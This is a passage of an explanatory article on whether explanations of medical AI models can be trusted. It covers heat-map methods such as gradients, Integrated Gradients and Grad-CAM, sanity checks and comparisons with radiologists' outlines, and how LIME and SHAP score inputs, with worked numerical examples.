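A silent trial can't show that a model helps anyone, because nobody acts on the model's output. Showing a benefit requires comparing care with the model to care without it, ideally in a randomised trial. In 2024, Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 such trials reported a positive result for their main outcome. This is encouraging, but the main outcome can be something like the number of lesions found, and finding more lesions doesn't always improve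 health. A trial also tests everything doctors receive from the model together. If they receive a heat map with each prediction, the trial can't show whether the heat map contributed anything unless another group gets the same predictions without it.

Monitoring may be the step with the least evidence behind it. Scanners, patients and treatments change, so the performance of a model that passed every earlier test can deteriorate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI systems in use, found many papers calling for clear ownership, channels for feedback and rules for withdrawing a model, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

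### The argument against relying on explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that validation more directly achieves what people want from explanations. The "false hope" is the belief that doctors or patients can judge the quality of an individual prediction by reading a local explanation of it.

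Ghassemi and colleagues' main example was a heat map from CheXNet. Even its brightest area contained both things a radiologist would use and things they would ignore. The map didn't show whether the network had responded to cloudiness in the lung, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the imaging equipment. Readers have to guess, and Ghassemi and colleagues argued that people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used themselves.

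They supported this with a distinction from *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas. The paper separates a description of how a model behaved, such as "the high potassium level added ten points to the risk score", from a normative evaluation of whether that behaviour was justified. Deciding whether ten points is the right amount for a patient on dialysis is normative, and it requires evidence from outside the model. Most people who call for explanations want to know whether a decision was justified, but current methods only describe the model's behaviour. Readers then use intuition to judge whether that behaviour was justified, often without noticing.

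Ghassemi and colleagues also objected that explanations have no performance guarantees. A developer can state a detector's sensitivity and specificity, but researchers rarely measure how often its heat maps are correct. A post-hoc explanation also adds a second source of error, because it only approximates the model. If a model were right in 90% of cases and its explanations were faithful in 80%, and these errors were unrelated, a doctor would get a correct prediction with a faithful explanation 72% of the time.

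The authors therefore recommended testing models thoroughly on as many different populations as possible. Medicine similarly accepts acetaminophen (paracetamol) because of trial results, although its mechanism is only partly understood. The authors advised regulators to be cautious about requiring explanations, but still considered explanations very useful to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

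This is a strong argument against using a heat map as proof that a diagnosis is right, but a weaker one for the claim that doctors can learn nothing from a local explanation. A description of what influenced a prediction can support a judgement when the reader has the medical knowledge to assess those influences. For instance, if a faithful explanation shows that a chest drain produced most of a pneumothorax score, a doctor can recognise that the model gave the score for a bad reason.

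Validation can also miss this kind of fault. Zech and colleagues warned that a model that relies on common medical practice, such as inserting drains, might perform well at other hospitals. It would then pass external validation and fail in the emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung don't yet have a drain. A subgroup analysis of patients without drains would expose the problem, but somebody has to think of running it, and an explanation may give them the idea.

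Validation also does not establish whether the prediction for an individual patient is right. Ghassemi and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that current explanations can do so either, so the doctor has to rely on other evidence, such as an examination or a second test.

They also conclude that explanations cannot yet increase users' trust. This is hard to reconcile with their evidence that explanations can make people overconfident, unless they meant warranted trust.

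### Plausible explanations and accurate models

Accuracy and plausibility can occur in any combination. The table shows what each could look like with a pneumonia detector.

| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model** | The heat map highlights a cloudy area of the lung, and tests at this hospital show that the detector is reliable. The doctor is rightly confident, although the map may not be faithful. | The heat map highlights a shoulder, but the detector is reliable. The map may be wrong, or the model may use a real but unfamiliar sign or a shortcut that happens to work here. The doctor may reject a correct result. |
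| **Inaccurate model** | The heat map highlights the lung, but most alarms at this hospital are false. The doctor is wrongly reassured. | The heat map highlights a shoulder, and the detector is unreliable. The doctor has a reason to be suspicious, and testing would confirm it. |

A doctor who sees only a plausible heat map can't tell which of the two models produced it. An implausible map is a useful warning only if such maps are more common with wrong predictions than with right ones, which researchers can measure.

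Suppose doctors at the hospital with 306 true alarms and 66 false ones find the explanation plausible for 90% of the true alarms and 40% of the false ones. About 275 true and 26 false alarms then have plausible explanations, so a plausible explanation raises the chance that an alarm is right from 82% to about 91%. But if doctors find 90% of the explanations plausible in both groups, the chance stays at 82%, and the explanations only make them feel more certain. An explanation used this way is itself a diagnostic test, so its sensitivity and specificity for detecting the model's errors need to be measured.

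Some researchers treat an explanation as evidence that a model is sound. *Clinical and radiographic factors associated with surgical approach selection*, a 2026 study of hip replacement, used SHAP to show which patient characteristics most influenced its model's predictions. The ranking matched established surgical reasoning, and the paper presented this as a sign that the model had not learned spurious correlations. But a model trained on surgeons' past choices is likely to reproduce their reasoning, whether or not those choices were best for patients. The paper also cited earlier work in which SHAP agreed up to 97.8% of the time with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's output changes with one input. Both methods describe the model, so their agreement doesn't show that its predictions are right.

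### How often explanations stand in for validation

Studies of explainable AI for ultrasound often present explanations without much validation. In a recent review of 387 such studies, Shi and colleagues found external validation in only 16.0% and a prospective design, in which researchers follow new patients, in 5.4%. In 72.4%, they could identify an explanation but no evaluation of it. Only 17 studies had tested their explanations, by asking experts, measuring faithfulness or stability, or checking clinical usefulness.

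The true figures are probably somewhat better, because the reviewers relied mostly on abstracts and other database records and read full papers only when necessary. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, whose reviewers did read the full papers, found some validation of the explanation in 193 of 371 studies. Most of those relied at least partly on the opinions of experts or users, and only ten used quantitative measures alone. The review warns that explainability could become a "checkbox" feature. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, another recent review, found that studies often included heat maps or feature scores, but fewer measured the quality of these explanations, and only a few tested the model on data from other institutions.

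The ultrasound and cancer reviews included only studies that used explainable AI, so without a comparison group their figures can't show whether having an explanation leads researchers to neglect validation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) didn't have that restriction and reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Only 16 used an explicit explanation method, 12 assessed calibration and 21 had some form of external validation. None of the studies with explanations had tested them comprehensively with clinicians. Explanations and validation were both rare, which suggests a more general problem in this field than explanations displacing validation.

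Suleiman and colleagues also found a reason why explanations of these models can look convincing. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model classified kidney disease that was already present instead of predicting it, often from the same laboratory values that doctors use to diagnose it. Explanation methods then frequently named creatinine and related measures as the most important inputs. Any kidney specialist would find that plausible, since doctors diagnose kidney disease partly from creatinine. Several of the models came close to 100% accuracy, but a model that relies on creatinine to detect existing disease adds little to the blood test.

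## Do heat maps show what an image model used?

Heat maps are the usual way to explain an image classifier's predictions. The common methods calculate them differently, so two methods can produce different maps for the same prediction by the same network. Whether a map faithfully shows what the network used depends first on how the map was calculated.

### How three common methods work

A gradient map, the simplest kind, measures how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel. If *S* is the score for a diagnosis and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the pixel's value in the map is

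gᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

This is a slope, the rate at which *S* would rise if pixel *i* became very slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same. For a toy model of two pixels with S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the slopes are 3 and −2 for every image. In a deep network, the slopes differ from image to image, and software computes them all at once by working backwards from the score through the layers.

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so it can miss an important pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single input *x*, whose output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though the output would fall to 0 if *x* did. Similarly, a white patch on an X-ray might be so pronounced that making it slightly fainter wouldn't change the predicted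 probability. A gradient map would then leave the patch unmarked.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image that contains no information, usually a black one. It fades the real image in and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here *b* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In practice, the software averages the gradients over 20 to 300 steps between the two. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. Likewise, for every network to which the method applies, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the real image and its output for the baseline.

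With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however much the network relied on it, because the first factor in the formula, xᵢ − bᵢ, is zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the method could undervalue the main sign of a pneumothorax, which is air outside the lung.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a method that uses feature maps instead of pixels. A convolutional network such as CheXNet passes small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. Filters in later layers respond to more complex patterns, so Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still show roughly where each pattern is.

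The method first gives each feature map a weight. To do so, it takes the gradient of the diagnosis's score *y* with respect to every number in feature map Aᵏ and averages these gradients over the *Z* squares of the grid:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

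Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

Take a network with only two feature maps, each with two rows of two squares. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and has a weight of 0.5. The second is [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and has a weight of −0.2, which means that the pattern it detects counts against the diagnosis. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 2]] − 0.2 × [[0, 3], [0, 0]] = [[0.5, −0.6], [0, 1]]

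and after the last step the map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The bottom right square is brightest, and the top left is half as bright. The other two squares look the same, although the bottom left contributed nothing and the top right contained fairly strong evidence against the diagnosis. A doctor looking at the coloured map can't tell them apart.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they only wanted features that supported the chosen label. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other things and located objects less accurately. Removing negative values makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but in diagnosis the evidence against a disease is often as important as the evidence for it.

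Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used network, has a 14 by 14 grid, so each square covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. In most networks the maps are also only approximate, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even though the same pattern may matter more in one part of the image than in another.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

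If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Their medical example was a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these scans produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

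Adebayo and colleagues used networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharper maps by discarding negative gradients as it works back through the layers, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

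In Integrated Gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a photographed bird was still recognisable after several more blocks of layers had been randomised. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

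The same researchers found that some heat maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the outline of the heart, and a viewer who expected an explanation might find medical meaning in those lines.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the first test on eight methods, using networks that detect pneumothorax and pneumonia in chest X-rays. A method passed if randomising the whole network made its map of an X-ray less similar to the original map than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays were to each other. The table shows the results for the methods described so far.

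| Method | Photographs, digits and clothes (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pneumothorax (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM is the only method that passed throughout. The reversal for Guided Backpropagation is odd if the test measures a fixed property of the method. The two groups used different criteria for passing, which may explain part of the reversal, but the choice of images probably matters too.

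Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made that argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Most of the photographs and digits that Adebayo and colleagues used contain a single object in the middle. A trained network should rely on that object, and an untrained network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. The two maps will then look alike even if the method is good. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew what the network had to use. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps of an untrained network marked both photographs, whereas maps of the trained network marked only the espresso. This was true of both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients. The evidence is mostly example images, but it shows that a method can fail the original test because of the task.

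*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), raised two further objections. One is that any change in a map counts in a method's favor. Two maps of random noise have nothing in common, so a method that returned pure noise would score very well, and the grainy maps that plain gradients produce have an unfair advantage.

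The other objection is that the maps should stay somewhat similar when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomization. This objection is weaker at the end of the test, when every layer is random.

Binder and colleagues also checked the maps by blurring parts of the image and measuring whether the network's score changed as the map implied it would. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which contradicts the ranking from the randomisation test.

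These criticisms make it hard to use the randomisation tests to rank methods or to rule one out permanently. Both groups of critics still accept the requirement behind the tests, that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. A developer can still run the tests on a particular detector. A failure would be a reason to investigate, but a pass is weak evidence because noise passes too.

### Maps that stay the same when the prediction changes

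Another test changes the image instead of the network. Attackers can make a network label a photograph differently by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Whatever the network relied on must then have changed, so a faithful map for the new label should look different. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) compared maps of photographs before and after such attacks, each for the label the network predicted. For all the existing methods they tried, the two maps looked the same.

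Selvaraju and colleagues had listed robustness to these images among Grad-CAM's merits. This robustness helps locate the dog in the picture, but it is a defect if someone wants to know why the network no longer classifies it as a dog.

Gu and Tresp proposed a method that subtracts the map for one label from the map for another. For a photograph of a sheepdog, the resulting map marked the dog's head before the attack and parts of the body and background afterwards. Their comparison relied heavily on inspecting examples and used ordinary photographs altered on purpose. The problem they identified can also arise without an attack. A radiologist who is unsure whether a shadow is pneumonia or a tumour needs to know what favoured one over the other, and separate maps for the two diagnoses may both cover the shadow.

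### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

Many medical studies use heat maps to show where the disease is, so Arun and colleagues also compared the maps from their eight methods with experts' markings. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map marks every diseased pixel and no others. For comparison, they scored a network that they had trained to locate the disease. They also averaged all the markings in their training and validation data and used the result as the same map for every X-ray.

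| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heat map methods, from worst to best | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| The same average marking for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one method, XRAI, did significantly better than the average marking. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. Its maps matched the disease best, but it failed the randomisation test for both diseases because the maps still looked much the same after the network's trained weights were randomised.

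Arun and colleagues also checked whether each method gave similar maps for two separately trained networks with the same design, and for two networks with different designs. Most methods did poorly on these two criteria, and none of the eight met all the criteria in the study. These two checks are less convincing as tests of faithfulness, because two networks can learn to detect pneumonia from different signs, in which case faithful maps should differ. The researchers acknowledged that the explanations need not agree, but considered some consistency desirable. A hospital would find it confusing if a software update left the diagnoses unchanged but moved all the highlighted areas.

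Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another, so a heat map can't be expected to match them perfectly. The study that introduced CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with experts' outlines, therefore compared heat maps with human performance. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew outlines to provide a human benchmark. The study tested seven heat map methods on three types of network. It measured overlap as the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. If a map marks 200 pixels, the reference outline contains 100 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/250, or 0.2. The study also measured how often the map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the reference outline.

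Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and it hit the right place 29.4% less often. The largest gap in overlap was for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. It had more overlap than the radiologists for atelectasis (a partly collapsed area of lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), perhaps because these often lack a sharp border and the radiologists disagreed about where to draw it.

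The maps also tended to match the outlines better when the network was more confident, though the relationship was weak across all ten findings combined. If it holds in practice, the maps are least reliable in the uncertain cases where a doctor would most want to see one.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

In all these comparisons, a low score can mean either that the method misrepresented the network or that it correctly showed the network had learned the wrong thing. For example, a faithful map of a network that detects pneumothorax from the chest drain will get a low score, because most of the drain lies outside the outline of the collapsed lung. Arun and colleagues and the CheXlocalize researchers both pointed out this problem. So had Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, who turned to mathematical requirements for explanations because they couldn't find an experiment that separated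 the two possibilities.

In the CheXlocalize work, the network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well (AUC 0.969), but the highest-scoring pixel of the Grad-CAM map was on the device only 35.5% of the time. It is hard to tell whether the map was wrong. Devices are bright and easy to see, so it may well have been, but the network could also have inferred that a device was present from other signs that the patient was seriously ill.

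In 2026, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. These models take an image and a question and answer in text. The researchers asked six of them whether particular findings were present in chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings. They kept a case only if it met three conditions:

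1. The model answered correctly.
2. The model changed its answer when image-editing software removed the finding from inside the box.
3. The model did not change its answer when the software edited the rest of the image instead.

In the 3,940 cases that remained, the model's answer demonstrably depended on what was inside the box. If a map marked another part of the X-ray, the mismatch could therefore not be explained by a badly trained model relying on the wrong area. The table shows the average overlap between the maps and the boxes, in per cent, when the models answered yes or no without first writing out their reasoning. Each column covers one of the three public collections the X-rays came from.

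| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Asking the model to identify its evidence | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| MedFocus, the researchers' own method | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and concluded that none was reliable. Asking the model for its evidence was among the worst. Gradient-weighted attention had the best result of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but that result overstates how well it worked. It captured 99.9% of the area inside the boxes, while only 39.3% of what it marked was inside them, which suggests that it marked almost the whole X-ray.

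MedFocus divides the X-ray into anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, blacks out each in turn, and measures how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. The region with the largest drop becomes the explanation. This is probably more reliable in principle than a gradient-based method, since it measures an effect directly, but the benchmark may favour it somewhat because it also defines importance by removing parts of the image. MedFocus is still far from solving the problem, with an overlap of 14.9% on VinDr-CXR.

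The experiment is limited to cases in which the model relied on the same place as the experts, and it assumes that the editing software removed the finding without leaving other traces. The six models were also fairly small, and anyone can download them. The researchers chose them because methods based on gradients or attention need access to a model's internal signals. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet often lacks that access, so it couldn't run these methods.

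### Heart tracings and microscope slides

Developers have also applied heat map methods to electrocardiograms (ECGs), colouring the parts of the tracing that supposedly mattered. ECGs make a good test because guidelines specify which part of each heartbeat a doctor should inspect for a given condition. For *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four networks, each to detect one heart condition, and applied 13 gradient-based methods to them. They averaged the maps over many heartbeats and measured how much of the total score fell in the part the guidelines specify.

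Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition. The hardest condition was myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Doctors recognise it mainly from the ST segment, a low stretch of the tracing between two peaks. A random map would have put about 38% of its score there. A widely used form of layer-wise relevance propagation put 4.6% there. Changing how this method treats the input raised the figure to 63.8% for the same network and recordings.

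Several common methods, including Integrated Gradients, multiply gradients by the size of the input or by its distance from a baseline, so tall peaks get high scores almost automatically. The modified version differs only slightly, using the sign of the input and ignoring its height. With Integrated Gradients, 96.2% of the score fell in the right place for right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that shows up in the tallest part of the beat. Only 29.0% did for ischaemia, so testing on the first condition alone would have made the method look excellent.

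Gumpfer and colleagues stated that they tested plausibility. They don't know that the networks relied on the ST segment, so the 63.8% could be the less faithful figure. But a doctor would draw very different conclusions about the same network depending on which map they saw, and couldn't tell from a single tracing which map to believe.

Methods disagree partly because the question of what a model used is ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If both inputs start at 0 and then become 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the smaller input determines the output. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, gives each input half, because the output would have stayed at 0 if either input had. Both answers are defensible, even though the function is fully known.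 The question of what a deep network used may likewise have no single correct answer until someone defines "used".

In pathology too, which method scores best depends on the test. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared several methods on networks that detect breast cancer cells in small pieces of lymph node images. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the pathologists' markings, with an overlap of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for SHAP and 0.38 for Grad-CAM. Costa da Silva also tested faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and averaging the drop in the predicted probability of cancer. SHAP did best, with an average drop of 0.61.

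Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinical work and SHAP for research that needs the greatest faithfulness. That seems backwards if doctors are meant to use the maps to catch errors, because a map that agrees with the pathologist isn't much help unless it also reflects what the network used. The faithfulness test isn't conclusive either. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that altered images can look unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the probability.

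The study also reports that more accurate networks had maps with better overlap (correlation 0.81). This would support the defence that a poor map often reflects a poor model, but the correlation is based on only three networks, each combined with five types of map. Their AUCs ranged only from 0.968 to 0.987, so the networks are too few and too similar in accuracy to establish a general rule.

Less is known about heat maps for the models that pathologists would use on entire slides. These slides are so large that the software analyses thousands of pieces and combines the results. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) note that researchers widely use heat maps to validate these models and look for new biomarkers, but have barely investigated whether the maps are valid.

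### A map shows where, not what

Even if a future method always marked exactly the pixels that influenced the prediction, a doctor would still have to work out what the network had detected there. Ghassemi and colleagues raised this problem, which they call the interpretability gap, in their criticism of the CheXNet heat map.

Selvaraju and colleagues made a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a cat. The map covered the animal but was too coarse to show why the network had predicted "tiger cat". They created Guided Grad-CAM to add the missing detail, and the combined map brought out the cat's stripes and pointed ears, which makes it look like a much better explanation. The added detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's parameters. A method that traces edges would show the stripes in the photograph whether or not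 the network had used them.

Heat maps can't show some medical signs. In ischaemia, the ST segment lies too high or too low, and colouring it doesn't show which. In atrioventricular block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, the interval before the main spike is too long, but no single point in the interval shows its length. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure can't capture such features, because it only checks where the score falls. The same difficulty arises with a pneumothorax, in which the normal markings of the lung are missing from part of the X-ray. If the heat map colours that empty area, the network could have responded to the missing markings or to something faint that the radiologist can't see.

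Naming the region, as MedFocus does, makes an explanation easier to read, but a label like "left lung" doesn't identify which feature in that region the network used. To find that out, researchers have to change one feature and keep the location the same, for example by digitally removing a shadow while leaving the ribs and blood vessels around it intact. They can then measure how much the prediction changes. This takes more work than producing a heat map, and it only tests the features that researchers thought to change.

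The highlighted location alone can be enough to reveal a shortcut when nothing there could be a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues, for example, found metal tokens in the corners of their X-rays, and developers have used heat maps to find other shortcuts of this kind.

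## Can feature scores such as SHAP and LIME be relied on?

LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for scoring a risk model's inputs. They change the inputs and record what happens to the output, so they can explain almost any model without access to its internal workings. SHAP is by far the more common of the two in medical research, according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*.

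### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* They reasoned that a model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply for patients who closely resemble one another, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. LIME therefore fits a simple model around a single patient:

1. The software creates many artificial variants of the patient, for example by replacing a high lactate with a normal one.
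2. It runs the opaque model on each variant and records the prediction.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the real patient.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the predictions. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

The fitting step looks for the simple model *g* that makes the following error as small as possible:

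error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the opaque model, *x* is the patient, *z* is a variant and *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*. The width σ determines how quickly the weight π falls with distance. LIME also penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of inputs short.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust the model. They acknowledged that if the model is strongly non-linear even among cases similar to the patient's, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring how well the simple model LIME uses for its explanation fits the original model's predictions, and showing the result to the user.

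### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline prediction among the inputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly. Because the effect of one input can depend on which others the model already has, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect.

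Suppose a sepsis model predicts a risk of 0.10 when lactate and heart rate are both normal. (Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infection.) It predicts 0.30 when only lactate is high, 0.20 when only heart rate is high, and 0.60 when both are. For a patient with both, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then heart rate | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
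| Heart rate, then lactate | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the patient's risk of 0.60 and the baseline of 0.10. For any number of inputs, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

*M* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the size of that set. The sum covers every such set, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample of them. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling combinations.

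Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights.

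LIME's usual weights give different scores from SHAP's. If each changed finding cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, LIME gives the same patient's lactate 0.36 and heart rate 0.26, which add up to 0.62 instead of 0.50. If every variant counts equally, the scores are 0.30 and 0.20, as with SHAP. The choice of width, which controls how quickly the weights fall, therefore changes the explanation, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's choices rest on rules of thumb.

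### Different models with the same scores

Model B differs from the sepsis model above (model A) in its predictions for patients with only one abnormal value.

| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only lactate high | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Only heart rate high | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both high | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP scores when both are high (lactate, heart rate) | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 |

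If the patient's lactate returns to normal while the heart rate stays high, the predicted risk falls to 0.20 in model A and 0.30 in model B. A doctor might well take a score of 0.30 to mean that the risk would fall by 0.30. That is correct for model B, but in model A the risk falls by 0.40 because the two findings reinforce each other, an effect that the averaged score doesn't show.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies under these conditions:

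- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for a set of baseline cases.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
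- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with quite different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. Suppose a user wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls as potassium increases slightly. Under the theorem, no rule for inferring the answer from the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The rule's specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, when each is measured on the model for which the rule works worst. A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

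A model with potassium as its only input shows why. For this model, completeness requires potassium's score to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If both are 20%, the score is zero, whether predicted risk is rising steeply, falling or flat at the patient's potassium level. Changing the model's predictions for very different patients would alter the average, and therefore the score, even if its predictions near this patient stayed the same. The proof uses the same idea to build models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but have identical scores.

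The theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover correctly, or inputs with only two possible values. Models A and B therefore illustrate the problem, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It doesn't cover LIME either, because LIME's scores need not add up. With the steeper weights used earlier, LIME would distinguish the two models, giving 0.36 and 0.26 for A but 0.30 and 0.20 for B. A plain gradient is enough to show how a model responds to extremely small changes in an input.

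The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is useless for a particular hospital's model, which may be much simpler than the theorem's conditions allow. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections, none of them from patients, and tried to use the scores to predict how the networks would respond to changes in their inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tables, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

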